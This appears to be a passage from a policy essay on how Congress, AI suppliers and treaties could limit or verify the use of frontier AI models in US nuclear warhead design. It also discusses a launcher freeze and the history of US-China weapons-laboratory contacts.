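Congress can impose a limit that a president does not want. In 2004 and 2005 it refused to fund the Robust Nuclear Earth Penetrator, a proposed bomb for destroying deep bunkers, and the project ended even though the Bush administration wanted it. Congress could similarly bar NNSA from spending money on frontier models for any warhead that has not entered production.

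Auditors can trace spending on a warhead programme, but the general computing budget pays for a chatbot that all staff use. A designer who asks o3 a question adds almost nothing to the cost of the W93. A spending ban would therefore have to apply to the work that staff charge to each programme, regardless of the model's price.

NNSA must already request authority before it designs a new or modified weapon. Congress could require each request to state whether AI had proposed or changed a nuclear component and how the laboratory had tested the result, with details in a classified annex. These reports would not restrict the use of AI, but they could show whether laboratories use it this way, which public sources leave unclear.

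The Federation of American Scientists recommends reporting rules mainly for AI connected with launch decisions, but another of its proposals would suit the laboratories. It suggests that officials should review, test and authorise a tool again before moving it from support work to a more sensitive function. Under this rule, Los Alamos scientists with permission to use o3 on ageing plutonium would need separate permission to use it on the W93.

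A supplier could also write a limit into its contract. None of the companies that supply the laboratories has published a contract term or general usage policy that limits a model to maintenance. A contract that listed permitted programmes might work. It could, for example, allow the yearly assessment of warheads in service and exclude the W93 and the WXX. Listing permitted subjects instead would fail, because maintenance and design depend on the same physics. The supplier would still need someone with a security clearance, such as the Energy Department's inspector general, to check compliance. Insisting on terms may also be risky for a company, as Anthropic's quarrel with the Pentagon shows.

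A checker could review a random sample of exchanges with the model instead of reading them all. If 1% of the exchanges concerned a forbidden design, a sample of 300 would contain at least one of them with a probability of 1 − 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 95%. Recognising it would be harder, because a question about how helium bubbles affect plutonium under pressure could come from someone assessing a 40-year-old pit or from someone designing a new one.

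### What an outsider could see

A limit that only Americans can check will do little to ease an arms race. An American auditor with a clearance could at least enter the building and question the scientist, which a Chinese official could not do.

Past treaties avoided this difficulty because governments limited things that others could find and count. *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (Baker, 2023) groups the methods by treaty type. Under the NPT, states declare their nuclear material, and inspectors measure it. Washington and Moscow watched each other's missiles by satellite, and later exchanged lists and sent inspectors to bases. A network of about 300 stations detects nuclear tests from the waves and particles they release. Baker found no known major failure in the strongest system of each type, although earlier inspections under the NPT had repeatedly missed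 secret facilities.

Inspectors would have nothing similar to count in a warhead simulation. A scientist exploring a new warhead changes the shape or materials in the input files and runs the same code on the same machine as for an old one, and the electricity use and number of processors can be identical. Only the input files would show the difference, and they contain secrets the laboratories protect. An inspector from a country without nuclear weapons might also learn from them how to build a weapon, and the NPT forbids the nuclear-weapon states to help with that.

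Baker's proposal for AI treaties would solve a small part of the problem. It would verify compliance with rules on training large models, using mechanisms built into the chips and inspections to confirm that nobody has tampered with them. Such a system might reveal that Los Alamos was training the frontier-class model it has proposed, but not how scientists used the finished model. Running a model once also takes far less computing than training it. Baker notes that the United States and the Soviet Union accepted inspections even at their nuclear bases, but those inspectors were counting missiles and didn't need to know how the warheads worked.

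Limits on later stages of the work are easier to check:

| What a treaty could limit | What a foreign government could observe | What it would miss |
|---|---|---|
| Use of AI in warhead design | Contracts, speeches and purchases of computers | Almost all of the work |
| New-design warheads | Flight tests, budgets and official announcements | The design work before those tests |
| Plutonium pits | Factory buildings, and output if inspectors may enter | The type of warhead each pit is for |
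| Nuclear explosions | Shock waves and radioactive particles | Very small explosions and all simulations |
| Launchers | Silos, submarines and bombers | Extra warheads on each missile |

### A freeze on launchers

Kimball proposes starting by having the five NPT nuclear-weapon states freeze their strategic launchers at current numbers. Each state could check the others' compliance with its own satellites and other intelligence. He estimates that the United States and Russia each have fewer than 800 launchers, China has about 550, and Britain and France have about 96 combined. He argues that a freeze would leave every country able to deter attack and would make it easier to negotiate on arsenals and on AI in nuclear operations.

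A freeze on the number of missiles and bombers would cap how many could carry a new warhead, however quickly AI helped design it, and verifying the freeze would not require inspecting computers. This would ease the fear that faster design will lead to ever more deployed launchers.

A freeze on long-range launchers would do less to limit the number and quality of warheads. 800 launchers would carry 1,600 warheads at an average of two each, and 3,200 at four each. The United States and the Soviet Union froze their missile launchers for five years in 1972, but both kept fitting missiles with several warheads. Laboratories could help a government do this again by designing lighter warheads. New START addressed the problem by also limiting warheads and letting inspectors count the warheads on selected missiles. A freeze would also leave out shorter-range weapons.

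China's figure includes silos that are still empty, so Beijing could fill them without breaking the freeze. It might still refuse, because it would be accepting a permanently smaller force. *A Personal Perspective of U.S.-China Nuclear Science and Security Cooperation* (Hecker, 2026) quotes Beijing's answer to calls for three-way talks: "one should not ask the restrained to do more".

### Contact between weapons scientists

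The account of Hecker, who directed Los Alamos from 1986 to 1997, shows what governments can learn about each other's laboratories without a treaty. In February 1994 leading figures from China's weapons programme visited all three American weapons laboratories. That October, Hecker and four colleagues visited the headquarters of the China Academy of Engineering Physics in Mianyang, where they saw facilities he called quite primitive. Their hosts discussed China's plans for maintaining warheads without tests. The Americans also concluded from such contacts that Chinese warheads probably lacked some standard protections against accidental explosions.

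Visits like these can reduce the suspicion behind the security dilemma. In the earlier example, if South's scientists knew the people at North's laboratory and had seen its equipment, they might reasonably think a dangerous new warhead less likely.

But friendly contact can still leave visitors with an incomplete picture of a laboratory's weapons, even when what they learn about the laboratory itself is accurate. On 7 October 1994, during the week of Hecker's visit, the academy tested a nuclear device at its site in western China without his knowledge. His hosts had told him that they wanted a few more tests for safety, but a later history by the Harvard researcher Hui Zhang describes this one as a step towards lighter warheads, which later let China put several on one missile.

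The US State Department kept the cooperation that followed to nonproliferation and the protection of nuclear material. The cooperation ended after a congressional committee under Representative Christopher Cox reported in 1999 that China had stolen American warhead designs. An expert panel led by Admiral David Jeremiah agreed that China had obtained secrets, but thought China had more likely used them to inform its own designs than to copy American ones. The panel also urged the government to weigh the value of contact before giving it up.

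Between 2003 and 2006 the two sides tried to resume cooperation. A Chinese general wanted a letter stating that the earlier cooperation had been legal and mutually beneficial. Brooks got Washington to agree to "legal" but not "beneficial", and the attempt failed. Hecker continued to meet with Chinese weapons analysts through Stanford University workshops on nuclear terrorism and North Korea. He now describes nuclear technical cooperation between the two countries as essentially nonexistent. China's academy has meanwhile kept up its ties with Russia's weapons institutes.

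The academy built most of its programme, and made its large investments in supercomputers, after contact with American laboratories ended. A sceptic could still argue that the contact helped to build the programme that now worries Washington, since Hecker accepts that the Chinese wanted to learn how the laboratories work and later adopted the American approach to stewardship. Americans now judge the academy's simulation work largely from published sources. Hecker thinks China may be close to the United States in raw computing power but behind in checking its codes against experiments.

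An exchange about AI could begin with that kind of checking, since scientists in both countries publish on it and can discuss it without discussing warheads. Each side would learn how much the other trusts its models, but not what it designs with them. Politics in Washington makes even this exchange unlikely. A recent congressional report, *Containment Breach*, accuses the Energy Department of letting China exploit American research, and Hecker finds the report alarmingly similar to the Cox Report.
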